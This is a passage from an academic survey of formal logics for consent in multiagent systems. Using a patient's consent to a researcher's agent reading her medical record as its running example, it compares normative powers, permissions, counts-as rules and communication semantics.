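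A designer who overlooks the difference may write the wrong kind of safeguard. Suppose the hospital forbids researchers to send requests through a clinic that is treating the patient. In the third variant of the story, Ruben breaks this rule. But the rule limits only what Ruben may do, so Vera's yes still ends his duty. He has permission to read the record, even though he obtained it in a forbidden way. If the hospital wants a yes obtained this way to have no effect, it must also limit Vera's power.

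Ruben receives a permission. Haque and Singh (2024), in *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT*, distinguish permissions from powers by whether the party's act changes any norm. When a manufacturer uses equipment that the purchaser has supplied, no norms change, so the contract merely authorises the use. When the purchaser cancels an order, a commitment ends, so the contract gives the purchaser a power. By this test, Vera exercises a power when she taps yes, and Ruben uses a permission when his agent reads.

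The test is easy to forget because English uses "may" for both. In one of Haque and Singh's examples, a company "may terminate this Agreement" on sixty days' notice. ChatGPT labelled the clause an authorisation, and Haque and Singh counted the answer as correct, although terminating an agreement plainly changes norms.

### Singh's nested norms

Singh's *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* (2013) treats authorisation and power as separate types of norm. Singh was working on the Ocean Observatories Initiative, in which laboratories, teachers and members of the public share ocean instruments and data. Each of his norms has a subject, an object, an antecedent and a consequent, and belongs to an organisation.

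- In an *authorisation*, the object permits the subject to bring about the consequent when the antecedent holds. If the subject brings it about when the antecedent does not hold, that is a violation.
- In a *power*, the object empowers the subject to bring about the consequent at will when the antecedent holds. Singh assumes for simplicity that the subject exercises the power by sending a message, so it need only "say so".

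He illustrates the difference with a system administrator who can admit new members by creating accounts but is not permitted to do so without approval from the membership department. If she creates an account anyway, the new member is still admitted, although the organisation may later revoke the account and punish her.

Singh also lets one norm be the consequent of another. His owner of an instrument has the power to authorise a user, which is very close to Vera's position. With $v$ for Vera, $r$ for Ruben and $h$ for the hospital, her power looks like this:

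$$\mathit{Pow}\big(v,\ h,\ \mathit{owns}(v,\mathit{record}) \wedge \mathit{member}(r),\ \mathit{Aut}(r, v, \mathit{study}, \mathit{read})\big)$$

The outer norm is a power that the hospital gives Vera, provided that the record is hers and Ruben is a member of the organisation. The inner norm is a permission that Vera gives Ruben, and it comes into force when she says so. She is the subject of the power but the object of the authorisation, because her consent exposes her to what Ruben may now do.

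The two norms can fail in different ways. If Ruben's agent reads the record when *study* is false, because the reading is for the insurer, Ruben violates the authorisation. Nobody has to decide whether Vera's consent was valid, because it never covered this reading. As with the separate commitments for separate purposes, though, someone must be able to tell a reading for the study from one for the insurer. The power is violated if its antecedent holds and Vera's attempt to exercise it fails. If the hospital's server loses her yes, the hospital has presumably wronged her, even though the only result is that a researcher did not read her file.

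Withdrawal is easier here than in the commitment model. Singh extends his six operations on commitments to every type of norm, and he lets the party who bears the liability cancel the norm. Vera bears the liability in Ruben's authorisation, so she can cancel it on her own on 20 March. She also doesn't need to create a new duty for Ruben, because members of Singh's organisations ought to do only what someone has authorised them to do.

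One of Singh's examples complicates this. An owner has the *power* to withdraw an instrument whenever she likes, but is *authorised* to do so only when nobody is using it. An owner who withdraws it in the middle of an experiment seems to get it back but break a rule. That might be reasonable for consent too, if Vera could always stop the reading but owed Ruben some notice. However, Singh also recommends that software block any unauthorised internal action. The software would then refuse Vera's withdrawal while the agent was reading, so she could not use her power when she most wanted to.

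### Deleting, creating or modifying a norm

In Singh's formula, Vera's yes creates an authorisation. *A Model of Normative Power* (Oren, Luck and Miles, 2010) defines normative powers more broadly, as powers to create, delete or modify norms, so a designer can represent the same yes in any of these three ways.

Vera might delete the norm that prohibits Ruben from reading. This gives him Hohfeld's privilege, but to withdraw consent she needs a second power, to create the prohibition again. She might instead create a permission and leave the prohibition in place. She can then withdraw simply by deleting the permission, which makes the prohibition apply again, but while both norms exist the system needs a rule that the permission overrides the prohibition. Or she might modify the prohibition so that it covers every reading except one for the sleep study. This records the limits of her consent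 most exactly, but each new researcher or purpose makes the norm longer.

These versions agree that Ruben may read the record on 10 March. They differ when Vera changes her mind or when two of her decisions overlap. Suppose she consents to two studies that both employ Ruben, then withdraws from one. If each consent created a permission, one permission remains. If the first consent deleted the prohibition, the second had nothing to delete, and it is unclear whether withdrawing from one study should restore the prohibition.

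### Consent as an update

Logicians have debated whether power is really a separate notion at all. In 1977, Lars Lindahl defined one party's power to impose a duty on another as a permission. Party $j$ has the power to make it $i$'s duty to bring about $\varphi$ if

$$P(\mathrm{Do}_j\, O\, \mathrm{Do}_i\, \varphi)$$

or in words, if it is permissible that $j$ sees to it that $i$ ought to see to it that $\varphi$. The definition is economical, because a logic of duties and permissions already contains everything it needs. But it turns a power into a permission to change norms, so the former priest has no powers left. Dong and Roy (2021), in *Dynamic Logic of Legal Competences*, make this objection in general terms. They keep the ordinary logic of duties, but they represent the exercise of a power as something that changes the model in which those duties hold.

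The model contains a set of possible states and, for each pair of parties, a ranking of the states. The notation $w \le_{r \to v} u$ means that state $u$ is at least as good as state $w$ with respect to Ruben's obligations to Vera. In a simple model, Ruben has a duty to Vera to stay out of her record if he stays out in all the best states.

A second structure describes the legal acts available to an agent. Each act has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and a postcondition, which specifies the legal facts the act makes true. The acts also have their own order. To update the model, one pairs each state with every act whose precondition holds there, then ranks the pairs by the order of their acts, using the old ranking of the states only to break ties. In Dong and Roy's example, Ivy has parked without displaying a permit. John, a parking officer, confirms this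 by writing a ticket, and after the update Ivy owes the city a fine.

Dong and Roy don't discuss consent, but their method can model Vera's yes. Her yes is one act, and two others rank above it in the order. One has the precondition that Ruben reads, the other that he stays out, and neither ranks above the other. The two extra acts are part of the mathematics, not things Vera does, and Dong and Roy warn against matching the acts in a model to real powers one for one. After the update, the best states include some in which Ruben reads, so he no longer has a duty to stay out. The states in which he reads keep their old ranking relative to each other. If those in which he stores the data safely ranked higher before, they still do, so his duty to store it safely remains, as Healey's examples of surviving duties require.

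The definition of power then follows. Let $T$ be any normative position that holds at present, and let $A$ be the set of acts in agent $i$'s action model $A_i$. The agent has a power over $T$ if

$$\bigvee_{a \in A} \langle A_i, a \rangle\, \neg T$$

This means that $i$ can now perform at least one act after which $T$ no longer holds. For Vera, $T$ is Ruben's duty, so she has the power to consent if

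$$\bigvee_{a \in A} \langle A_v, a \rangle\, \neg O_{r \to v}\, \neg E_r\, \rho$$

where $\rho$ is again the reading of the record. The angle brackets require the act's precondition to hold. If the precondition of Vera's yes is that she is awake and alert, the formula is false while she is under sedation. She then has no power, and there is nothing for her tap to exercise.

Dong and Roy also consider a simpler definition, in which an agent has a power over a position if the position would hold after one of the agent's acts. This definition is too broad. Ruben's duty to Vera would still hold after John wrote Ivy a parking ticket, so John would have a power over Vera's medical record. Requiring the act to change the position avoids this problem. It also means that Vera's power changes when she uses it. Before 1 March she can end Ruben's duty, and afterwards she can restore it, but she never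 has both powers at once.

Dong and Roy take their treatment of directed duties from an earlier account by Markovich (2019), *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights*. According to Sileno and colleagues' summary, she defines power as a potential. Vera has a power over Ruben if a certain behaviour of hers would, by legal necessity, affect some normative relation that involves him. To model the change, Markovich borrows the "public announcement" from the logic of knowledge. An announcement permanently removes the states that conflict with it.

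This is awkward for consent, which Vera must be able to withdraw. Dong and Roy's updates, by contrast, are reversible. In their example, John's superior, Mary, can cancel the ticket, which restores a model with the same structure as the original. Vera could withdraw similarly, by an act that again ranks the states in which Ruben stays out above those in which he reads. The person who acts need not be a party to the relation, so the same definition covers a registrar who marries two people or a court that rules a contract invalid. A court or a guardian could therefore hold a power over Ruben's duty to Vera.

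*Modeling dynamics of legal relations with dynamic logic* (2024) builds such a logic differently, specifying agents' abilities to change facts separately from their powers to change claims and duties. It can therefore describe someone who can open a file but cannot change who may open it. Dong and Roy model only "pure" legal acts, such as entering a contract, apart from the signing or speaking that brings them about. Their model can represent Vera's consent but not the tap on her phone, and connecting the two requires a counts-as rule.

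### Who, how and what

Sileno and colleagues summarise three dimensions of a legal power distinguished by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Qualification* concerns who can hold the power, *performance* the manner and form in which the holder exercises it, and *subject-matter* the rights and duties the holder can create or change. For example, Vera might have the power only because she is an adult patient, have to exercise it by answering in the hospital's app, and be able to use it for her own record but not her brother's.

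The models cover these dimensions unevenly.

| Model | Qualification | Performance | Subject-matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | Entry requirements for a role, and the antecedent of the power | A message from the holder | The consequent, which may be another norm |
| Dong and Roy | The precondition of the act | Left out | The postcondition and the new ranking |
| Markovich, as Sileno and colleagues summarise her | Only the party who holds the power | "A certain behaviour" of that party | The normative relation that changes |
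| Sileno and colleagues | Left for later work | An action that causes a condition | The condition it causes |

Oren, Luck and Miles's distinction between creating, deleting and modifying norms belongs in the last column. Sileno and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their framework, which treats the whole institution as one agent with desires and abilities and derives from these which acts the institution should want. Tested on the freedom to marry, it gave the correct result that $y$ should not marry $x$ off, but also the result that $x$ should not marry, because it had no way to mark $x$ as the person entitled to decide. A model of consent with this gap could not distinguish Vera saying yes from her sister saying yes.

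Some failures of consent fit Hart's scheme well. Sedation may remove a qualification, a slip of the thumb is a fault in the manner of performance, and an agreement to become a slave falls outside the subject-matter. Deception and pressure are harder to place. When Ruben conceals the insurer, Vera still seems to meet Hart's conditions, since she is a qualified patient who answers in the app about her own record. One could call the manner of her answer defective and add a precondition that nobody has lied to her or threatened her. Singh's antecedents and Dong and Roy's preconditions can include this requirement, but a designer has to think of it.

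### A yes from someone without the power

Suppose Vera's sister picks up the phone and taps yes. In Singh's account, the sister is not the subject of the power, so her message creates no authorisation. In Dong and Roy's, she has no suitable act available. In both models, her tap has no effect because she lacks the power, which is what void consent requires.

*Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) models powers differently, using two layers to find mismatches between what agents are able to do and what they have the institutional power to do. One layer is a Petri net, a diagram in which agents' actions move tokens from place to place, and an action is possible only while the right tokens are present. The other layer lists each agent's current powers and duties. Rules connect the layers, for example by ending a broker's duty to sell when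 the broker sells.

These rules apply whether or not the agent had the power to act. Marino and colleagues use the list of powers only to judge whether an act was legitimate, and they note that the model does not separately determine whether an act without power has its intended effect. If a rule in this style gave Ruben his permission whenever the yes button registered a tap, the sister's tap would trigger it. The model would classify the tap as illegitimate but still list the reading as permitted.

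This design is sensible for auditors, who want to discover that an unauthorised tap is possible before it happens, but it doesn't protect Vera after the tap. A designer who sees "power" in a specification therefore needs to check whether acting without that power has no effect or is only marked as a violation.

### Passing consent on

Marino and colleagues' main example shows that agreement can give the other party more than a permission. An owner leaves goods with a broker and empowers the broker to sell them. When the broker sells, the buyer becomes the new owner, although the old owner has never met the buyer. If Vera's consent worked like this, Ruben could read her record and also decide who else may read it.

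In Singh's notation, the two kinds of consent look quite different. With $x$ for some other researcher, Vera's yes might produce either of these norms:

$$\mathit{Aut}(r, v, \mathit{study}, \mathit{read})$$

$$\mathit{Pow}\big(r,\ v,\ \mathit{member}(x),\ \mathit{Aut}(x, v, \mathit{study}, \mathit{read})\big)$$

The authorisation lets Ruben read, while the power lets him permit $x$ to read and exposes Vera to decisions that he will make later. Neither norm implies the other. For example, a hospital administrator might have the power to let researchers open a file that she may not open herself.

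Ordinary consent to a reading seems to include only the authorisation, so Vera keeps her claims against everyone else. If Ruben sends the file to $x$ and $x$ reads it, $x$ breaches a duty to Vera, whatever Ruben told $x$. Ruben's own software agent can read the file without a breach, because it reads on his behalf and nobody new has gained a permission. An outside service that the agent pays to summarise the file might be Ruben's tool or another reader, depending on what the service may do with the data.

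Singh's 2013 account may contain a loophole. The operations it extends to all norms include assignment, by which the party who benefits from a norm transfers it to someone else. The party who benefits from an authorisation is the one who receives it, so the account, read literally, would let Ruben assign his permission to the insurer without asking Vera. Singh's 1999 version required the creditor to have authorisation before assigning a commitment, and a hospital would be wise to impose the same condition on permissions.

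The problem is more pressing when agents act for people all day. Apeiron (2025), in *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*, imagines a user who consents to an agent sending meeting invitations and lets it pass that consent on, so that other agents can forward the invitations. One of those agents then invites someone the user doesn't want there. Apeiron asks where one consent ends and another begins, and whether the user has waived the right to decide who comes.

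The difference between power and permission makes her question more precise. If the user gave the agents an unlimited power to invite, the guest has a valid invitation and no agent has done anything wrong. If the user gave them the power but prohibited them from inviting competitors, a competitor still has a valid invitation, and the user's complaint is against the agent that sent it. If the user limited the power itself to inviting non-competitors, a competitor's invitation has no effect, however genuine it looks to the recipient.

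For a meeting, the prohibition may be kindest, since it spares an innocent guest. For medical records, the power itself should be limited, because Vera's main interest is that the insurer never has permission. Singh's ocean project faces a similar danger but relies on a prohibition. Users may not share resources with outsiders, and the organisation threatens to eject those who do because it cannot prevent the sharing. The threat gives users a reason to comply, but ejecting Ruben would not get the record back from the insurer.

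Whether Vera's yes conferred a power may depend on a few words in the request. Suppose the request said that Ruben "may share the record with research partners". This could mean that he may send the file to people who already have permission to read it, or that he can give them that permission. If it means the latter and the insurer counts as a partner, the insurer reads the record with Vera's permission, and she can complain only about how Ruben obtained her yes. The request might even let partners admit partners of their own. Diver notes in a definition of legal powers that, in law, a person can have a power to confer powers. After two or three such steps, Vera could not name the people she has supposedly allowed to read her record.

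Vera's withdrawal on 20 March must then reach all of them. In Singh's account, Ruben's permission and $x$'s permission are separate norms, so cancelling one apparently leaves the other in force. Vera can cancel both, since she is the object of both, but only if someone has told her that $x$ exists. A designer could instead make $x$'s permission depend on Ruben's, so that cancelling Ruben's also ends $x$'s.

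Even then, an agent may keep the means to act. In the broker example, bankruptcy ends the broker's power to sell, but the broker can still sell the goods if the owner has already given the instruction and the goods are still in the shop. The opposite mismatch occurs after a sale, when the broker keeps a power to sell goods that are gone. Marino and colleagues prove that a designer who may only remove things has to repair these faults in different layers, changing the rules to delete the leftover power and changing what the broker is able to do to stop the bankrupt broker. When Vera withdraws, the hospital must therefore update its list of permissions and also disable the credentials that Ruben's agent, and anyone the agent admitted, could still use to open her file.

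## How does an utterance come to count as consent?

When Vera taps yes on 1 March, her phone sends a message to the hospital's server, and Ruben's duty to stay out of her record ends. Dong and Roy's logic covers the legal change but not the tap. Singh's account of powers assumes that the holder can exercise a power by saying so. Neither explains why this message changes Ruben's duty when most messages from her phone don't. The usual explanation is a counts-as rule, which gives an act an effect within a given institution under given conditions.

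The philosopher John Searle wrote such rules in the form "X counts as Y in context C". For instance, raising a hand counts as making a bid in an auction. In Vera's case, X is the message, Y is consent, and C is whatever else must be true for the message to count as consent.

When someone does one act by doing another, the two are still different acts. In *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, Artikis, Sergot and Pitt give the example of closing a meeting by banging the table with a wooden mallet. The meeting closes if the chair does this, but goes on if a visitor makes the same noise.

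*A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, by Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, distinguishes what an action causes from what it counts as. Vera's tap causes her phone to send the message, which a flat battery could prevent. The message counts as permission for Ruben only if a rule makes it so and the rule's conditions are met.

The same act can count as different things in different institutions. *Formalising the institutional interpretation of actions in an extended BDI logics* (Adam, Louis and Demolombe, 2008) gives the example of a nod, which means "yes" in France and "no" in Bulgaria. The hospital might count Vera's tap as consent while the law of her country requires a signature. Ruben would then have permission under the hospital's rules but not under the law, so a model needs to record which institution each rule belongs to.

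### Jones and Sergot's conditional

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot turned Searle's formula into a logic in a 1996 paper, *A formal characterisation of institutionalised power*. They write $p \Rightarrow_s q$ for "in institution $s$, $p$ counts as $q$". Adam and colleagues use this connective together with an operator $D_s$, where $D_s\,p$ means that $p$ is official in institution $s$. Two axioms connect the symbols:

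$$(p \Rightarrow_s q) \rightarrow D_s(p \rightarrow q) \qquad \text{(SD)}$$

$$(p \Rightarrow_s q) \rightarrow (p \rightarrow D_s\,p) \qquad \text{(SC)}$$

SD makes it official that $q$ is true if $p$ is. SC makes $p$ itself official whenever $p$ is true and counts as something.

Suppose the hospital, $h$, has the rule $m \Rightarrow_h q$, where $m$ means that Vera has sent "I agree" and $q$ means that Ruben may read. Once she sends the message, SC gives $D_h\,m$ and SD gives $D_h(m \rightarrow q)$. In this logic, whatever follows from official facts is also official, so $D_h\,q$ holds and Ruben officially has permission to read.

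None of these steps depends on what else is true. Even if Vera is sedated, $m$ is still true and $D_h\,q$ still follows. A fact can therefore defeat consent in this logic only if it appears in the rule. Defeasible versions of counts-as also let a separate exception block the conclusion.

SC is also a strong assumption about record-keeping. If the hospital's rule requires Vera to be alert, and she is alert when she agrees, her alertness becomes official automatically, without anyone having to examine her. The logic describes what follows from the facts but not how the hospital would learn them.

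### The power schema

Adam and colleagues define an institutional power as a counts-as rule with five parts:

$$\mathit{power}(i, s, \mathit{cond}, \mathit{proc}, n) = \big(\mathit{cond} \wedge \mathit{done}(i, \mathit{proc}, \top)\big) \Rightarrow_s n$$

Agent $i$ has a power in institution $s$ if $i$'s performing procedure *proc* counts as the normative result $n$ when condition *cond* holds. The term $\mathit{done}(i, \mathit{proc}, \top)$ means that $i$ has just performed the procedure. Its last argument can specify something that was true beforehand, and $\top$ leaves this unspecified.

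Now suppose that Vera, like Ruben, has a software agent, and that this agent sends "I agree" for her. With $a$ for her agent and $r$ for Ruben, the power might be

$$\mathit{power}\big(a,\ h,\ \mathit{cond},\ \mathit{send(\text{"I agree"})},\ P\,\mathit{done}(r, \mathit{read}, \top)\big)$$

where $P$ means "it is permitted that".

This version gives the power to the agent. If the hospital prefers to give it to Vera, it needs a further rule that makes the agent's message count as hers. In this logic, if $p$ counts as $q$ and $q$ counts as $t$, then $p$ counts as $t$. So if the agent's message counts as Vera's agreement, and her agreement counts as permission, then the message counts as permission. But this also holds when the agent replies "I agree" to a request that Vera has never seen. To prevent this, the hospital must make the agent's message count as hers only when she has told the agent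 to agree.

Permissions in this language are impersonal, so $P\,\mathit{done}(r, \mathit{read}, \top)$ does not record that the permission is towards Vera. A designer who accepts Healey's argument about directed permissions would have to extend the language. The logic also does not allow a reading to be both officially forbidden and officially permitted in the same institution, so the hospital's standing rule against reading needs an "unless the patient has agreed" clause.

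Defeating conditions belong in *cond*. Adam and colleagues' language contains an operator for belief, with $B_v\,p$ meaning that Vera believes $p$, so a designer can write a condition about her mind directly:

$$\mathit{cond} = \mathit{alert}(v) \wedge (B_v\,\mathit{study} \rightarrow \mathit{study})$$

This condition requires that Vera be alert and that, if she believes the record is for a sleep study, it really is. It fails in the insurer variant because her belief is false, and in the sedation variant because she is not alert. In both cases "I agree" does not count as consent, and Ruben's duty stays in force. The schema can therefore represent both defects and their effect on what Ruben may do.

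Their own examples use the condition for simpler things. When a client sends a purchase order, the supplier becomes obliged to process it if the client has filled it in correctly. A separate rule permits a client to order only if it has the supplier's catalogue. A client that orders without the catalogue owes 100 dollars in damages, but the order still binds the supplier. The example does not depend on what either company believed about the deal.

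Slides for the same work, which Adam, Demolombe and Louis (2008) titled *Formalising the institutional interpretation of actions in an extended BDI logic*, include an example much closer to consent:

$$\mathit{power}\big(\mathit{mayor},\ \mathit{FrenchRepublic},\ \mathit{agree}(i,j),\ \mathit{declareMarried}(\mathit{mayor},i,j),\ \mathit{married}(i,j)\big)$$

A mayor can marry two people by declaring them married, on condition that they agree. The couple's consent is the condition, written $\mathit{agree}(i,j)$, and it is either true or false. The schema explains how the mayor's words make a marriage, but not how the couple's words make an agreement. One could apply the schema again, with "I do" as the procedure and agreement as the result, but that power would need its own condition. If the bride says "I do" because her father has threatened her, whether the mayor's declaration marries the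 couple depends on whether $\mathit{agree}(i,j)$ is true, and the example gives no way to decide that.

### Able, empowered and permitted

Other researchers use counts-as rules to track how each event in an institution changes what its members may do next. Artikis and colleagues specify a version of the contract-net protocol, a standard procedure for assigning work. In their version, a cartographer calls for bids to explore a region and awards the job to one of the explorers who bid.

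The specification distinguishes what an agent can physically do, what it has the institutional power to do and what it is permitted to do. Every agent in the example can send any message at any time. An explorer's bid is "valid" if the explorer had the power to bid when it sent the message, and only a valid bid lets the cartographer award that explorer the job. An agent has a power only if a rule gives it that power.

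An explorer has the power to bid when four conditions hold. The right-hand column gives equivalents for Vera's power to agree.

| Condition on the explorer's bid | Equivalent for Vera's yes |
|---|---|
| The cartographer has validly called for bids in this round | Ruben has validly asked |
| The bid is for the task in the call or a related one | Her answer concerns the record he asked about |
| The deadline has not passed | The request has not expired |
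| The explorer has made no valid bid in this round | She has not answered already |

All four equivalents still hold if Ruben lies about the insurer or Vera is sedated. Her yes is therefore valid in this sense, although it fails several of Singh's 2022 criteria for valid consent. The two senses of "valid" are easy to confuse in a specification, and Artikis and colleagues say that the term is not ideal.

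They deliberately leave out the explorer's mind. In the open systems they write about, different parties build the agents and nobody publishes how their own agent works, so the rules refer only to what outsiders can observe. They do suggest one way to include a personal quality. A role may have preconditions, and an agent could use a certificate to prove that it meets them. A hospital could use this to require proof of mental capacity before someone takes on the role of consenting patient.

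But a certificate from January would not establish that Vera is alert on 1 March. She would need to lose the role when the anaesthetist starts work and regain it some hours later. In the contract-net example roles are "rigid", which means they cannot change while the protocol runs. Artikis and colleagues say that roles can be made changeable, but that this requires more rules and slows the software when it answers queries about the specification.

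An advantage of this approach is that it can answer such questions. In one test with a cartographer, three explorers and at most two rounds of bidding, Artikis and colleagues used a program called the Causal Calculator to check whether an agent could ever have the power to do something without the permission to do it. The program found no such state within 22 steps, the length of the longest possible run. The hospital could check in the same way whether Ruben can ever gain permission while Vera is sedated, and find the fault before any patient uses the system. But someone has to have thought of sedation first, because the question can't be written unless the specification has a term for it.

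### Declarations in artificial institutions

Fornara, Viganò and Colombetti, in *A Communicative Act Library in the context of Artificial Institutions*, split the counts-as rule into two parts. A convention pairs a type of message with a type of institutional act. The message then performs the act if three contextual conditions hold:

- The sender has the institutional power to perform the act. Fornara and colleagues call this "authorisation", but they mean a power and not a permission.
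- Everyone whose institutional position the act affects receives the message.
- The system is in a suitable state.

For example, only the auctioneer can open an auction, the participants must receive the message, and the auction must not be open already. The institution can add further requirements, such as at least two participants.

The library includes a message type called "agree", but sending it commits the sender to do something, and Vera only wants to let Ruben act. Since the library has no message type for giving permission, she has to declare that his commitment to stay out is cancelled:

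$$\mathit{Declare}\big(v,\ r,\ \mathit{setCancel}(r, v, \neg\mathit{read})\big)$$

As the creditor, Vera has the power to cancel this commitment. Ruben receives the message, and the commitment is in a state that allows cancellation. The declaration succeeds, and it would also succeed if she were sedated, deceived or afraid of losing her treatment.

The requirement about receivers does deal with one failure of consent. If Vera's message saying yes never reaches Ruben, it does not cancel his duty. The requirement is less welcome if she later withdraws by declaration, since Ruben would keep his permission if that message failed to arrive.

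*Formal Specification of Artificial Institutions Using the Event Calculus* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2008) adds a time limit to requests. The event calculus is a logic in which an event can make a fact true, and the fact stays true until another event ends it. An "agree" message creates a commitment only if the request is still open, and a request that nobody answers by its deadline is cancelled, so Vera's silence cannot turn into agreement. The rule for accepting requires only that the request is open and its deadline has not passed, although the resulting commitment must also meet some timing requirements.

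They also let agents assign and remove powers while the system is running. Their *Specifying Artificial Institutions in the Event Calculus* (2009) describes institutional power as a *status* that lets an agent create or change institutional facts. A hospital could use this to deal with sedation. A nurse would declare Vera's power to consent suspended before the operation and restore it afterwards. Anything Vera agreed to in between would be void, and Ruben's agent could see from the system why. The method depends on the nurse remembering to do this, and the nurse's power needs its own limits, because someone who can suspend Vera's power to agree might also suspend her power to withdraw.

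### Misfires and abuses

Most work on agent messages descends from J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), which treats speaking as a way of acting. Austin sorted the ways such acts go wrong into two main groups. In a **misfire**, the act is not performed because there is no accepted procedure for it, the person or the circumstances are wrong for the procedure, or the people involved carry it out incorrectly or incompletely. For example, a visitor who bangs the mallet does not close the meeting, because he is the wrong person to do so. In an **abuse**, the act is performed but something is wrong with it. For example, a man who says "I promise" with no intention of keeping his word still makes a promise, but an insincere one.

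In the power schema, a misfire happens when *cond* is false, the wrong agent acts, or nobody completes the procedure. An abuse still satisfies the rule's conditions, so the normative result follows.

If Vera says yes while planning to accuse Ruben of snooping, her consent is what Austin calls an abuse. Ruben still has permission, but Vera has behaved badly. Consent under sedation fits better under misfires, because Austin requires the people involved to be appropriate for the procedure. Whether a sedated patient is appropriate depends on the hospital's rule. If the rule requires only that the sender be a registered patient, the consent has not misfired by the hospital's standards.

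Deception is harder to classify. In the insurer variant, Ruben commits an abuse by lying about his purpose, but Vera's yes is sincere, because she believes him and means him to read the record. If a designer treats the whole exchange as an abuse because Ruben lied, the act of consent still succeeds and he keeps his permission, which is the same result the commitment model gave. To deny him the permission, the designer must treat Vera's yes as a misfire and make the truth of Ruben's statement a condition for her consent to succeed.

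Voidable consent is neither a misfire, which never takes effect, nor an abuse, which takes full effect. Austin noted that people can do almost anything under duress, by accident or by mistake, and that the law may call such acts void, or voidable for duress or undue influence. But he regarded these as problems with actions in general and left them out of his classification. It therefore doesn't cover the clinic variant, where Vera thinks her treatment depends on agreeing, or the slip of her thumb. Designers who adopt the distinction between misfires and abuses need to add their own rules for pressure and mistakes.

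### Singh's public meanings

The systems of Artikis and of Fornara and Colombetti avoid referring to an agent's mind. In 1999, Singh had argued in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that a language for open systems should not make the meaning of a message depend on its sender's beliefs. The most common way to define a message at that time was by what the sender believed and intended, and a standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, was defining its messages this way.

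Singh's philosophical objection is that communication is public, and something clearly happens when agents exchange messages, even if they do not have the "right" beliefs. The practical objection is that nobody can check a belief without access to the inside of the agent. Singh adds that even someone who knew every detail of the agent's construction could not determine its beliefs uniquely, given current theories of belief. If consent required Vera's agent to hold a certain belief, Ruben could never be sure that he had consent, and a dishonest agent could always deny having agreed.

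Singh therefore turns mental states into public claims. Following Habermas, he holds that the sender of any message claims that the message is true (objective), that the sender is sincere (subjective) and that the sender is justified in sending it (practical). Each claim is a social commitment, so others can challenge it. When Vera sends a message permitting Ruben to read, the commitments are as follows, where $G$ is again the context group, here the hospital.

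| Claim | Commitment | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | $C(v, r, EF\,\mathit{read})$ | The reading may happen |
| Subjective | $C(v, r, \neg\, v\mathsf{I}\,\neg F\,\mathit{read})$ | Vera does not intend that it never happen |
| Practical | $C\big(v, G, \mathit{permit}(v, r, \mathit{read}) \leadsto \neg C(r, G, \neg RF\,\mathit{read})\big)$ | Her saying so means that Ruben has no commitment to refrain |

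$F$ means "eventually", $E$ means "on some possible course of events", $R$ means "on the actual course of events", and $v\mathsf{I}$ means "Vera intends". The arrow $\leadsto$ is a strict form of "if ... then".

In the practical claim, Vera commits herself to having the authority to free Ruben from his duty, but making the claim does not give her that authority. If her sister taps yes, she makes the same claim, but it is false. The sister has therefore breached a commitment to the hospital, and Ruben's duty remains. The hospital's rules, and therefore any conditions the designer has written into them, determine whether the claim is true.

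The three claims differ in how easily outsiders can test them. Outsiders can compare an objective claim with the facts and check a practical claim with whoever runs the institution. To test a subjective claim, they would have to infer Vera's intentions from her other messages and actions, such as a note telling a friend she will make sure nobody ever reads the file. Singh thinks such inferences are too unreliable for open systems, and that designers cannot use the subjective part of the meaning there.

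A rule that ignores what the speaker believes or intends works well for defining an order or a bid. In Singh's examples, raising your hand at an auction counts as bidding, and pressing "submit" in an online shop authorises a charge to your credit card, whether or not you mean it to. Shops could hardly operate without such a rule. But the same rule would make a sedated patient's tap count as consent to share her medical record. Several of Singh's 2022 criteria, such as capacity and attention, concern facts that his earlier semantics treats as irrelevant.

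Restoring the subjective claim would not solve the problem, because it covers only sincerity. In the insurer variant, all three of Vera's claims are true. The reading may happen, she does not intend to prevent it, and she has authority over her own record. The false claim is in *Ruben's* message, where he told her that the record was for a study. Singh interprets each message by itself because this is simpler, though he acknowledges that Habermas would object. So a defect in Ruben's request has no effect on Vera's reply. A designer would have to connect the two in the protocol, for example by making her permission depend on the truth of what he said when he asked.

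Facts about the mind can also enter the rules through public evidence. A nurse's entry on a chart is as observable as a tap, and the hospital can make it official that Vera is sedated. The designer can then choose between two conditions on her power to consent:

$$\neg\,\mathit{sedated}(v) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \neg D_h\,\mathit{sedated}(v)$$

With the condition on the left, Vera's yes is void whenever she is in fact sedated. Ruben's agent may have no way of knowing that she is, so it could breach a duty on 10 March without being at fault. With the condition on the right, the agent can check the official record before relying on her answer, but if the nurse forgets to record the sedation, Vera's yes takes effect anyway. The condition on the left seems better for a consent that exposes her medical history, with an excuse for a researcher who checked the record and found nothing. Official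 records are less useful against the insurer, because the hospital's entry about the purpose of the study comes from Ruben.

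## What does a model built for consent itself contain?

Commitments, powers and counts-as rules all have uses besides consent, so a hospital that applies one of them to Vera's yes has to adapt it. Apeiron and colleagues presented a model designed specifically for consent at the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems in May 2025. They take authorisations and commitments from Singh's 2013 account of norms. They define consent as an action by which two agents settle norms between themselves, without an outside authority imposing them, and deny that it is another type of norm.

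They were dissatisfied with consent management providers, the services many websites use to comply with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. These services record what a visitor agreed to and look it up when someone asks, but they don't help an agent like Ruben's work out whether it needs consent, whom to ask, or whether one consent implies another.

Apeiron and colleagues define consent as an action that "removes the normative consequences" of infringing a social norm for some purpose and under some conditions. The norm must protect the consent giver's "sovereignty", the things she has rights over, such as her body, her goods and her knowledge. Vera's sovereignty includes her medical record.

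Taken literally, this definition describes a pardon more than a permission. If consent removed only the consequences, Ruben would still infringe a norm by reading the record but would escape the penalty. On Healey's view, valid consent removes the duty itself, so there is no infringement to pardon. The formal part of the paper fits Healey's view better than it fits the paper's own definition, because in that part an action is no longer prohibited once the consent is in force.

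### Four requirements

From the philosophical literature, Apeiron and colleagues draw four requirements for a model of consent.

- Consent requires an act, and the act is enough. If a traveller silently gives up on a suitcase at an airport and a stranger takes it, the stranger has no consent, even though the owner no longer wants it. An insincere yes, by contrast, still counts.
- Each consent is specific to one agent, action, goal and set of norms, and a change to any of these makes a new consent. A shopping site breaks this requirement if it infers from a customer's behaviour that she is pregnant and recommends products for pregnancy before she has said that she wants such recommendations.
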